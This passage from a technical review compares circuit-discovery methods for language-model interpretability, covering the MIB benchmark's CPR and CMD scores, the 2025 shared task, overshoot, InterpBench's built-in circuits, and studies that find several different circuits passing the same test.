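The sum runs over all edges (u, v) in the circuit. Mueller and colleagues call the entries in u's output vector neurons. N_u is the set of u's neurons, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. An edge counts as 1 if the circuit includes all of u's neurons and as 0.5 if it includes half of them. Dividing the total by the number of edges in the model gives the circuit's size. A circuit that includes a component includes all of that component's outgoing edges.

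As a result, early components add more edges to a circuit than late ones. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small feeds the three inputs of each of the 132 heads in later layers, all 12 MLP blocks and the output. These 409 edges are 1.3% of the model's 32,491, too many for any of the four smallest circuits. A head in the last layer has only two outgoing edges, to that layer's MLP block and to the output. With whole components, several of the smallest circuits would have been empty, so Mueller and colleagues ran their node-level methods, which score components rather than edges, on single neurons.

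### Results for the baseline methods

Mueller and colleagues scored each method on the model-task combinations where the model performs well enough. The table gives averages over 11 combinations on the public test sets, counting addition and subtraction as one task. It includes only methods they ran on all 11. Unless otherwise marked, the attribution methods used counterfactual replacement values in their search.

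| Method | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.30 | 0.09 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Node-level attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Node-level attribution patching | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| EAP with mean values | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Information flow routes | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Random | 0.27 | 0.72 |

EAP-IG-inputs has the best average on both scores. It beats plain EAP by a large margin on CPR but by less than 0.01 on CMD, so a researcher who wants circuits that match the model gains little on average from the extra runs that integrated gradients require.

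The averages also hide large differences between tasks. For Llama, EAP-IG-inputs has a CMD of 0.22 on ARC Challenge but 0.00 to two decimal places on arithmetic, where its circuits match the model almost perfectly at the sizes that count toward the score.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that node-level circuits do poorly, probably because each component brings so many edges with it. For Llama on both parts of ARC, the two node-level methods have a CPR of 0.26, within 0.01 of random. On MCQA, however, the node-level method with integrated gradients has the highest CPR of any baseline for both Gemma (1.71) and Llama (1.87), where EAP-IG-inputs scores 1.64 and 1.05. Its circuits perform the task well but resemble the model less than those from EAP-IG-inputs, with a much worse CMD (0.29 against 0.06 for Gemma and 0.33 against 0.14 for Llama).

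Mueller and colleagues had enough compute to run exact patching on three combinations. It ranked first on only one of them, so it does not set the upper limit for methods that approximate it. The table also includes uniform gradient sampling (UGS), the mask-learning method that they ran on the same three combinations.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI: CPR / CMD | Qwen, IOI: CPR / CMD | Qwen, MCQA: CPR / CMD |
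|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| UGS | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.03 | 1.17 / 0.20 |

Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations: they used fewer prompts for exact patching, and exact patching doesn't capture the joint effects of edges. The second can't fully explain the result, since EAP-IG-inputs also scores each edge separately, and UGS, which evaluates many edges at once, isn't the best method overall either.

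The UGS scores on IOI also show how far the two goals can diverge. UGS trains its masks to keep the model's output unchanged. A method whose circuits matched the model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of 0.999, so UGS's scores of 0.97 and 0.98 are close to the best possible result for that goal, but they rank far below EAP-IG-inputs on CPR.

### The leaderboard and the private test sets

MIB's circuit leaderboard has one tab for CPR and one for CMD. Researchers upload either a score for every edge or component, or nine finished circuits, and the organizers evaluate them on the private test sets. Each row gives the plain average of a method's results and a second summary computed after passing each result through the sigmoid function, which keeps one very high result from dominating. A CPR of 1 becomes 0.73 and a CPR of 3.2 becomes 0.96, so a gain of 2.2 shrinks to 0.23. Both summaries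 cover only the combinations of model and task that a researcher submitted, so two averages are comparable only if they cover the same combinations.

For most combinations, the baselines score about the same on the public and private sets. The average CPR of EAP-IG-inputs is 1.56 on the public sets and 1.47 on the private ones. MCQA scores change more, from 1.64 to 1.05 for Gemma and from 1.16 to 1.61 for Qwen. Each MCQA test set has only 50 questions, so differences of this size between two methods may not mean much.

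The largest drop, for Llama on ARC Challenge, is harder to explain. The CPR of EAP-IG-inputs falls from 0.98 to 0.31, which is close to random, and that of plain EAP falls from 0.82 to 0.26. Each set has 586 questions, so chance is an unlikely cause. But the CMD of EAP-IG-inputs is 0.22 on both sets. The circuits for CMD come from the ranking by absolute score, and those for CPR come from the ranking by signed score. The signed ranking may therefore transfer badly to new questions, or one of the CPR evaluations may contain an error.

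### The 2025 shared task

The 2025 competition on MIB was part of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analyzing language models. According to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the competition ran from May 14 to August 1 and allowed two leaderboard submissions a week. This limit makes it harder to tune a method to the private test sets by trial and error. Teams could submit results for only some of the models and tasks. Arad and colleagues give scores for five of the eight circuit methods. These include Mondorf and colleagues' hybrid ensemble, which averages edge pruning with three attribution methods; Nikankin and colleagues' edge selection, which starts from EAP-IG's scores; and Brunello and colleagues' path scoring.

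Arad and colleagues label all the results as private test scores, for both submissions and baselines. But the baseline scores are those Mueller and colleagues published for the public sets. For example, exact edge patching has CPRs of 2.30, 1.21 and 0.85 in both the shared task's results and MIB's public results, but 2.39, 1.20 and 0.87 in MIB's private results. The shared task therefore seems to compare private scores for the new methods with public scores for the old ones. The table below gives both versions of the baseline scores.

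| Method | Test set | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | public | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | private | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.61 |
| Exact edge patching | public | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Exact edge patching | private | 2.39 | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| Hybrid ensemble (Mondorf and colleagues) | private | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Edge selection (Nikankin and colleagues) | private | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
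| Path scoring (Brunello and colleagues) | private | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Several gains shrink or disappear when compared against the private figures. The hybrid ensemble's lead over the best baseline on IOI falls from 0.13 to 0.04 for GPT-2 Small and from 0.25 to 0.15 for Qwen. On MCQA, the ensemble's small lead becomes a deficit of 0.42, although the size of that test set makes the figure unreliable. The edge selection method loses its lead over EAP-IG-inputs on IOI, tying it for GPT-2 Small and trailing it by 0.02 for Qwen.

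The edge selection method still improves on EAP-IG-inputs for Llama on IOI, with a CPR of 2.39 compared with 2.08 on the public set and 2.04 on the private one. It also scores slightly higher on arithmetic and on ARC Easy with Gemma. For GPT-2 Small, the hybrid ensemble still scores well above EAP-IG-inputs, which supports Arad and colleagues' view that combining methods is worth pursuing.

Arad and colleagues also write that all the submissions match or beat even the strongest baselines, which is too generous for two of them. The path scoring method does well for GPT-2 Small, but for Qwen on IOI its CPR of 0.35 is close to the random baseline's 0.28, and its CMD is 0.57. The edge selection method matches the best baselines on CMD to within about 0.01 on most tasks, but for Llama on MCQA its CMD is 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner overall because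 the best method depended on the score. They did not compare how much computation the methods needed.

### Circuits that outscore the model

The highest CPR among the baselines is 3.20, for EAP-IG-inputs with Gemma on IOI. The full model contributes 0.25 to every CPR, and the other nine sizes have a total weight of 0.749. Their average faithfulness, weighted by size, is therefore (3.20 − 0.25) / 0.749, or about 3.9. The circuit track uses the third-name counterfactual for IOI, so the fully ablated model's logit difference should be close to 0. A faithfulness of 3.9 would then mean that, on average, the circuits favor the right name by nearly four times as many logits as Gemma does.

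The circuits score the right name above the wrong one by a wider margin than Gemma does, because they leave out components that reduce that margin. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this overshoot. It does not make the circuits more accurate than Gemma, which already ranks the right name higher in almost every sentence.

The same method has a CMD of 0.04 for Gemma on IOI, but this score comes from different circuits. The circuits with an average faithfulness of 3.2 must have a CMD of at least 2.2, because their average is 2.2 above the line at 1. The two sets of circuits differ because the edges were ranked by signed score for one and by absolute score for the other. The circuits with an average faithfulness of 3.2 amplify Gemma's preference, while those with a CMD of 0.04 reproduce it.

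### Matryoshka Attribution's lead

Overshoot matters most for the method at the top of the leaderboard. In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that the edge-level version of Matryoshka Attribution ranked first, with an average CPR of 5.6 on the private test sets, compared with 1.95 for the second-place method. Matryoshka Attribution led the runner-up by 46% to 343%, depending on the model and task. On the public sets, its lead over all the methods that Arora and colleagues tuned and tested themselves was statistically significant for both edges and components.

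An average CPR of 5.6 means that circuits smaller than the full model have an average faithfulness of about 7. If faithfulness were capped at 1, no method could score above 0.999, so at least 4.6 of the 5.6 points come from overshoot. The runner-up would still score at least 0.25 with the cap, unless its circuits do worse than the ablated model, so the capped scores could differ by at most 0.75. The actual lead is 3.65, so at least 2.9 points of it, or about four-fifths, come from overshoot.

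Vaidyanathan and colleagues reached the same conclusion in October 2026 by comparing Matryoshka Attribution with their own method, JuntaLearner. They took the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released for MIB's 12 combinations and divided the area under each faithfulness curve into the parts below and above 1. Most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead in CPR came from the part above 1. They also summed 1 − CMD, where higher is better, across the combinations. JuntaLearner's total was 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution's was 1.0.

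A total of 1.0 is lower than the 3.0 that a ranking would get if it recovered nothing until it included the whole model (about 0.25 for each combination). This doesn't mean the circuits are worse than random ones. CMD treats a faithfulness of 2 as exactly as bad as 0, because both are 1 away from the target. Arora and colleagues trained for a large logit difference, which is the first of MIB's goals, so their circuits do badly on the score for the second.

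### Alternative scores

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose the circuit recognition score (CRS), which removes overshoot and gives small circuits more weight:

CRS = Σ w_j · min(1, f_j) / Σ w_j

Here f_j is the faithfulness at the jth circuit size, capped so that any value above 1 counts as 1. The weight w_j is the distance between neighboring sizes on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 0.1% to 1% is as long as the step from 10% to 100%. Each of MIB's ten sizes has between 9% and 11% of the total weight. The four smallest together have 39%, compared with 1.4% in CPR. The useless method with a CPR of 0.25 has a CRS of 0.09.

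Vaidyanathan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two rankings of components for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. Circuits built from the first ranking recover some of the behavior even at the smallest sizes. Circuits built from the second recover none of it until they include about 1% of the components, after which their score rises above 1.

| Score | Early recovery | Late recovery with overshoot |
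|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The late ranking also scores better on CMD, even though CMD counts overshoot as an error. CMD uses the same weights as CPR, so the failure of the smallest circuits hardly affects the score.

Under CRS, Matryoshka Attribution still has higher faithfulness than JuntaLearner on MIB, because its average curve rises earlier. Overshoot therefore explains most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead on CPR, but the method would still lead without it. The comparison puts JuntaLearner at a disadvantage, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran it only once on each combination and did not tune it for MIB.

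Across MIB's 12 combinations, JuntaLearner was ahead on two tests that MIB lacks. Both patch the circuit and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The first, kill, measures how much task performance the model loses. The second, net, subtracts the average damage to other tasks from that loss, so a circuit scores poorly if the model needs its components for everything. Each method thus does best on the tests that resemble its training.

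Arora and colleagues describe two flaws in CPR. Very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can hide low faithfulness at others, and large circuits dominate the score. They propose a measure called compactness, which is the share of prompts on which a circuit prefers the right answer to the counterfactual's answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Its maximum is 1, and preferring the right answer by a wider margin does not raise the score.

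Matryoshka Attribution does better than integrated gradients on compactness or slightly worse, depending on whether the circuit consists of edges, components or smaller units. Arora and colleagues could put it ahead by training more often on small circuits, but this lowered its CPR somewhat. They also found that two older mask-learning methods, trained at a single circuit size, had high CPRs but lower compactness than simple gradient-based scores. A high CPR is therefore weak evidence that a method finds good small circuits.

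### Reasons to keep CPR

CPR is a reasonable score for Mueller and colleagues' goal of finding which components help a model perform a task. A ranking that correctly puts harmful components last produces overshoot. If the score were capped at 1, that ranking would look no better than one that mixes in some harmful components and still reaches 1. Mueller and colleagues decided against fixed bounds because they could not tell in advance what the best and worst possible scores are in a real network, so any bound would discard information.

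Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that the logit difference captures partial effects that compactness misses. If a circuit reduces the wrong name's lead from 3 logits to 0.5, it has recovered much of the relevant computation, but its compactness does not change because the wrong name still has the higher logit. CRS keeps this advantage of the logit difference because it caps the logit-based ratio instead of replacing it.

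These arguments support CPR as a measure of which components help, but not as a general measure of circuit quality. They also don't address how to weight circuit sizes, which is a separate choice from the cap, since a researcher could keep overshoot in the score and still average over sizes on a logarithmic scale. A CPR of 5.6 is hard to use in a claim about how a model normally produces its answers, because circuits with several times the model's logit difference are not doing what the model does.

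### Other results from 2026

Rankings differ mostly in how they order MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues compared Matryoshka Attribution with other methods at the component level. The weaker gradient-based methods ranked attention heads in an order similar to Matryoshka Attribution's, but ranked MLP blocks in a clearly different one. Exact patching and the other strong methods agreed with Matryoshka Attribution more closely. A study that ranks only attention heads may therefore miss much of the difference between good and poor methods.

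In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues (a different group with the same first author) also tested RelP on MIB. They replaced the ordinary gradients in EAP and EAP-IG-inputs with RelP's, ran both versions on Llama, averaged the results over three random seeds and compared them with the baseline scores that Mueller and colleagues had published. They conclude that RelP works well for edges between heads and MLP blocks, as well as for the individual neurons that are the main subject of their paper, though they tested it on only one of MIB's models.

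Saurez and colleagues used CPR and CMD to evaluate their scoring method, which needs neither gradients nor patching. They report results comparable to those of gradient-based methods on IOI, MCQA and subject-verb agreement, in four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

### Model size

MIB's largest model, Llama-3.1 8B, dates from 2024. Even at this size, the results for the larger models come from fewer methods. Mueller and colleagues excluded any method that took more than a week to run, so exact edge patching has no scores for Gemma and Llama. UGS has none for these models either. In the shared task, the hybrid ensemble has scores only for GPT-2 Small and Qwen.

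Newer methods reduce computing time. On Llama, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes to rank the attention heads for the slowest task, while exact patching of each head took 97 minutes. The number of runs JuntaLearner needs does not depend on the number of heads, so its speed advantage should grow with model size. On the two smaller models that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested, exact patching was faster.

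Methods that need less compute would make it possible to test larger models, but the existing scores are a poor guide to the results. Exact edge patching is the best baseline for GPT-2 Small on IOI but falls well behind EAP-IG-inputs for Qwen on the same task. Path scoring drops from 2.24 to 0.35 between the same two models, although Qwen has only about four times as many parameters. Since the ranking of methods changes this much between two small models, there is little reason to assume that the ranking for an 8-billion-parameter model holds for much larger ones.

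## Testing methods on models whose circuit is known

Faithfulness measures what a circuit can do when the rest of the model is disabled, but it doesn't show whether a method has found the edges the model uses. Researchers can check this directly only if they already know the correct circuit, and the surest way to know it is to build it into a model.

### Precision, recall and AUROC

Suppose a model has 1,000 edges, 50 of which form its circuit. A method selects 40 edges, and 30 of them are in the circuit. Its precision, the share of selected edges that belong to the circuit, is 30/40 = 75%. Its recall, the share of the circuit that it found, is 30/50 = 60%. Faithfulness measures neither, because a faithful circuit can include edges that do nothing and can leave out a backup component that matters only when another component fails.

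Recall is especially hard to establish without a known circuit, because the researcher has to show that nothing is missing. Wang and colleagues' test removes the same heads from the IOI circuit and the full model. Running it on every subset of the circuit's 26 heads would mean testing 2²⁶ sets, or about 67 million. An edge-level circuit with hundreds of edges has far too many subsets to test.

Precision and recall depend on how many edges the method selects. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the whole ranking. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5 on average. A score below 0.5 means the method tends to rank the circuit's edges below the others.

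### How InterpBench builds in a circuit

The tool Tracr compiles a short program directly into transformer weights, so the circuit is known from the start. Miller and colleagues used such a model to compare zero and resample ablation. However, most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, which makes it very different from a trained one. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore train a new transformer to do the same computation as the compiled model, in the same places.

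They first assign each head and MLP block in the template to a counterpart in the same layer of the new model. The new model has more heads than the program needs, so some of its heads have no role and should stay outside the circuit. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw two inputs at random, a base and a source.
2. Pick a component of the template and replace its activation on the base input with its value on the source input. Do the same to its counterpart in the new model, and adjust the new model's weights so that the two outputs match.
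3. Pick a component of the new model that has no role and replace its activation in the same way. Adjust the weights so that the output is still the right answer for the base input.
4. Run the new model on the base input without any replacement and adjust the weights toward the right answer.

Step 3 distinguishes this procedure, strict interchange intervention training, from an older version that never tests the components meant to have no role. Gupta and colleagues found that these components affected the answer in models trained without step 3. They trained their 16 main models until every replacement in steps 2 and 3 had the intended result on validation data. The full collection has 86 models, all but one of which come from compiled programs for tasks such as reversing a sequence or removing repeated tokens. The exception performs IOI with a simplified circuit of one duplicate-token head,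 one S-inhibition head and one name mover.

In the IOI model, replacing a single component of the circuit changed the answer on 48% to 100% of inputs, while replacing one outside the circuit changed it on at most 0.1%. But these circuits are known only for the kind of replacement used in training. When Gupta and colleagues inserted zeros instead (zero ablation), some components outside the circuit had large effects, and in one model this changed every answer. They acknowledge that the built-in circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

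### Scores on MIB's IOI model

Mueller and colleagues used this approach to train their own IOI model, with 6 layers, 4 heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Training took 70 hours on one GPU. A transformer of this shape has 1,108 edges if they are counted as in GPT-2 Small. The table compares each method's AUROC on this model with its CPR on IOI in GPT-2 Small.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CPR, GPT-2 Small |
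|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 1.82 |
| EAP with mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with optimal values | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 1.85 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Node-level attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Node-level attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.28 |
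| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 2.30 |

Exact edge patching has the best CPR and the worst AUROC. EAP with mean values has the second-best AUROC, although its CPR is close to random. EAP-IG-inputs, the best baseline on average for both CPR and CMD, only ties on AUROC with information flow routes, a non-causal method. The CPR and AUROC scores come from different models, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a researcher choosing a method for IOI would choose differently depending on which score they used.

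EAP scores slightly higher on AUROC with mean and optimal replacement values than with counterfactual ones. AUROC compares a ranking with a list of edges and involves no ablation, so this result fits the view that counterfactual values do better on CPR and CMD partly because the search and the test then use the same kind of replacement. However, the differences are small, and all the AUROC scores come from a single model. The random baseline scored 0.44 instead of 0.5, which suggests that chance can shift a score by several hundredths.

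### Exact patching below chance

Mueller and colleagues give two explanations for exact patching's weaker results: it used fewer prompts, and it scored each edge separately. Neither accounts well for a score of 0.28. Using too few prompts would make the ranking noisier, and noise moves AUROC toward 0.5, not below it. Exact patching also used fewer prompts on GPT-2 Small, where it did best. EAP scores edges separately too, but it reached 0.73.

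A score this far below 0.5 means that the ranking distinguishes the circuit's edges from the others but tends to place them lower. The reversed ranking would score about 0.72, close to EAP. This could happen if the ranking used signed scores and replacing many of the circuit's edges raised the logit difference, because those edges would then come last. This is a guess, but it is consistent with results from InterpBench, where Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on their 16 main models, including ACDC, which also makes real replacements. When one score from each method is picked at random, ACDC's AUROC is higher than plain EAP's 91% of the time. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from EAP with integrated gradients.

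Real replacements can therefore find built-in circuits. ACDC differs from MIB's exact patching in two relevant ways. It keeps the edges it has already removed out of the model while it tests the next one, and it measures how far the output moves in any direction, so an edge cannot rank last for having a negative effect. Ranking edges by the absolute value of their exact patching scores on the same model would help distinguish these explanations.

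Errors can also come from the known circuit used as the answer key. InterpBench's training controls whole attention heads and MLP blocks, not the edges between them. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that copying InterpBench's listed edges into an edge-level test can leave out signals that the original component-level circuit keeps. They had to include every outgoing edge of each circuit component and then check that the outputs still matched. An edge-level AUROC can therefore depend on how researchers convert the circuit into edges.

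### Newer tests with known circuits

Geng and colleagues also used known circuits to test faithfulness as a metric, measuring it by how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the model's. They took ten InterpBench circuits and swapped parts of each for other parts of the model, keeping the number of edges the same. They then checked whether the more faithful of two circuits also agreed more often with the model's answers on new prompts.

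When the replacement values came from other prompts, faithfulness scores ranked the known circuit and an altered one in the wrong order in at most 9.3% of comparisons, and the difference in agreement in those cases was tiny. With zeros as the replacement values, the error rate reached 77% in one model. In another it was 72%, and the circuits wrongly ranked higher agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average. The agreement test used values from other prompts, which gives faithfulness scores based on such values an advantage. Even so, a high faithfulness score under zero ablation is poor evidence that a method has found the right circuit.

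In August 2026, Tan, Maynard and colleagues extended InterpBench to train a neural network that predicts which edges belong to a circuit (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*). They trained it on 25 models with known circuits, tested it on 16 others, and reran InterpBench's five methods on those 16.

A method can have a high AUROC even when its top-ranked edges are wrong. The circuits in these models are small, with a median of 5.7% of the edges, so a few wrong edges at the top of a ranking hardly affect the score. Suppose a model has 1,000 edges, 50 of them in the circuit, and a method ranks 50 wrong edges first, then the circuit's 50 edges, then everything else. Each circuit edge ranks above 900 of the 950 edges outside the circuit, so the AUROC is about 0.95, even though none of the top 50 edges are in the circuit.

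Real methods did better than that, but a method could still have a nearly perfect AUROC and miss more than 40% of the known circuit's edges. EAP with integrated gradients had a median AUROC of 0.975, but its median precision and recall were both 58% when Tan and colleagues let it select no more edges than the known circuit has. ACDC had an AUROC of 0.979, a precision of 71% and a recall of 56%.

The ranking also depended on which cutoffs the ROC curve included. The AUROC figures for these two methods use every available cutoff. With only the ten circuit sizes that MIB uses, EAP with integrated gradients replaced ACDC as the method with the highest median.

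Edge-level subnetwork probing, which learns a mask, preserved behavior better than the new neural network, with an average CPR of 0.95 against 0.82. But it was only slightly better at finding the known edges. Its average precision, a summary of precision across circuit sizes, was 0.51, against 0.49 for the neural network.

### Whether built-in circuits are too simple

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and that each does only one task, whereas a language model does many at once. The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues left out 48 of its models because their circuits duplicated those of eight others. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* introduces *AgenticInterpBench*, a benchmark for testing explanations of known circuits. It has 163 annotated components across 84 circuits,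 or about two per circuit. Adding harder cases is difficult. When Tan and colleagues tried to train models for 30 more programs, 21 failed to reproduce their program's behavior.

One reply is that the strictly trained models resemble ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds on compiled, strictly trained and ordinarily trained models and compared how accuracy changed as ACDC removed components. The correlation with ordinary models was 0.80 for the strictly trained models and 0.57 for the compiled ones. The strictly trained models also had a weight distribution much closer to an ordinary model's than the compiled models did.

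Having weights similar to those of ordinary models makes these models more realistic than compiled ones, but similar weights don't imply similar circuits. Strict training penalizes the model when a component outside the circuit affects the answer. For later models, Gupta and colleagues replaced a random half of these outside components at once to prevent backup behavior. A benchmark without backup components leaves out a problem that methods face in ordinary models such as GPT-2 Small.

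Gupta and colleagues also argue that a method that can't find accurate circuits in these models won't find them in large ones. If so, failure on InterpBench is informative even if success is not. Their argument is reasonable, but a method can also fail because of something peculiar to these models. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models until they were perfect, and suggest that this may explain plain EAP's poor results. EAP might do better in an ordinary model with larger gradients. Exact patching gives another reason for caution, since it fails on MIB's built-in circuit but leads the baselines on GPT-2 Small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also mentions concerns that results on synthetic models may not transfer.

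### Published circuits as answer keys

Some researchers avoid artificial models by treating a circuit that people found in an ordinary model as the right answer. Conmy and colleagues evaluated ACDC this way. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, did the same for a method that adds noise to components and learns which ones harm the model's performance most when disturbed. They counted a component of GPT-2 Small as correct if it belonged to the published circuit, both for IOI and for a task in which the model completes a date range with a later year. Their method beat the others on IOI but did worse than ACDC on the date task. They suggest that the date task is harder to learn because it has many right answers. An incomplete published circuit could produce the same result, and the comparison cannot rule that out.

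The IOI circuit has known gaps. Gupta and colleagues replaced components of GPT-2 Small one at a time on 10,000 IOI sentences and recorded how often the answer was wrong.

| Components of GPT-2 Small | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the published circuit | 2.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Outside it | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

When components outside the circuit are replaced one at a time, the typical error rate is about the 0.7% that Wang and colleagues measured without any intervention, so most of them probably have little effect alone. But a quarter of the circuit's components also do no more damage than that, and some components outside the circuit do more damage than some inside it. Redundancy may explain the weak effects inside the circuit. The first MLP block is a clearer problem, because replacing it made 99.9% of the answers wrong, yet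 the published circuit doesn't list it because Wang and colleagues did not study individual MLP blocks. A method that correctly finds this block gets no credit for it, or is even penalized.

A method may also agree with a published circuit because it uses the same prompts and replacement values as the original researchers, and so makes the same omissions. Comparing methods against published circuits can hide real differences between them. Conmy and colleagues found that subnetwork probing did about as well as ACDC on published circuits, but on InterpBench the component-level version of subnetwork probing was clearly worse than ACDC (p ≈ 0.0004).

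Published circuits are still useful evidence. Geng and colleagues found that the IOI circuit, written as 963 edges, gave the same answer as GPT-2 Small on 99% of new prompts. They tested published circuits alongside alternatives rather than assuming the published ones were best. A new method that misses the Name Mover Heads has probably failed, because several kinds of experiments support their role. If the method adds a head that Wang and colleagues left out, only further interventions can show whether the method or the published circuit is wrong.

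## When several circuits pass the same test

"The correct circuit" is well defined in a model with a built-in circuit, but in an ordinary model researchers have only their tests, and very different circuits can pass the same one. The CD-T method in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit from Seth and colleagues, finds an IOI circuit as faithful as those found by EAP and its variants. The EAP circuits contain the attention heads that Wang and colleagues identified by hand, but the CD-T circuit contains none of them. The model may be able to do the task in more than one way, or the test may be too weak to distinguish a real mechanism from a subset of edges that happens to work.

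### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For each circuit, they deleted all the other neurons and connections and checked whether the circuit alone still gave the right answers. They found 85 circuits that made no mistakes.

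Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the neurons' activations. The average circuit had 536 readings, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network. In networks with two neurons per hidden layer, the median number of explanations was 38. With five neurons per layer it was 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. A researcher could choose the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation.

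XOR is an easy test to pass because it has only four combinations of inputs. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once also reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model has to compute far more than these networks, but it also has far more edges, so the counts don't indicate how many circuits it has for a task.

### Nearly separate circuits for IOI

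Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 Small. They learned a mask for IOI, then a second one with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. Both circuits ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96. These shared edges are 4.1% of the edges that appear in either circuit, compared with about 1.9% for random circuits of the same sizes. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was more than 91% accurate.

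Chen and colleagues attribute this to the many ways small contributions can add up. Suppose 30 edges each add between 0 and 0.1 to the logit difference. They form more than a billion sets, and the totals all lie between 0 and 3, so many sets must have almost the same total. If the right answer leads by a comfortable margin, such small differences don't change the answer. This argument explains why alternative circuits exist, but it doesn't show that the full model relies on each of them.

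A stricter test leaves fewer alternative circuits. When Chen and colleagues trained edge pruning only to choose the right name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6%, compared with 34% when they trained it to match the model's probabilities for all tokens. They also ran ACDC with the heads in different orders. The edges common to every run made up about half of an average circuit with counterfactual replacement values, but only 14% with zeros.

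Most of the study's circuits come from zero ablation, which can produce a circuit that does the task differently from the full model. In 20 runs with the overlap penalty, 11 edges appeared in every IOI circuit, and three of them were 86.7% accurate by themselves. These three form a single path from the input through the first MLP block to one attention head and then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a Negative Name Mover Head, which makes the names it attends to less likely. With its other inputs set to zero, nothing makes the head attend to one word more than another. It would then lower John's score more than Mary's only because John appears twice. If so, the three-edge circuit solves IOI by counting names, while the full model relies mainly on heads that copy the right one.

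Chen and colleagues also argue that no edge is essential. When they banned all three edges, the search found no good circuit for IOI as a whole (average accuracy was 52.3%), but it did find good circuits for each order of the names separately. Within each order, however, the right answer is always in the same position. It is the first name in sentences that start "Mary and John" and continue with John, and the second name in the other order. A circuit for one order can therefore succeed without detecting which name repeats, so these results are weak evidence against a common core for the full task.

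### Word frequency in Pythia models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which shares an author with Chen and colleagues' paper, tests whether circuits with different edges also compute different things. In it, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from earlier in the prompt, so that after "A B C D", some unrelated words and "A B C" again, they should continue with "D". The researchers drew the words from four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, and added a control condition with words from all four. They ran ACDC on three separate samples for each condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

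Separate samples from the same word-frequency band produced quite different circuits. In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. The circuits still seemed specialized by word frequency. Two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, by 1 to 3 percentage points depending on the model. In all but the smallest model, circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words.

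These differences had little effect on performance. On average, a circuit was only 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate on its own condition than on the others. Circuits from different samples of the same band did about equally well on each other's test data. Transfer was most uneven in the 1.4B model, where circuits for more common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer words, and circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common ones. The authors attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger.

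They also looked for edges shared across conditions. The edges common to all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. The edges common to at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70M parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions worked badly because edges can substitute for one another, so a useful edge may be missing from one or two circuits.

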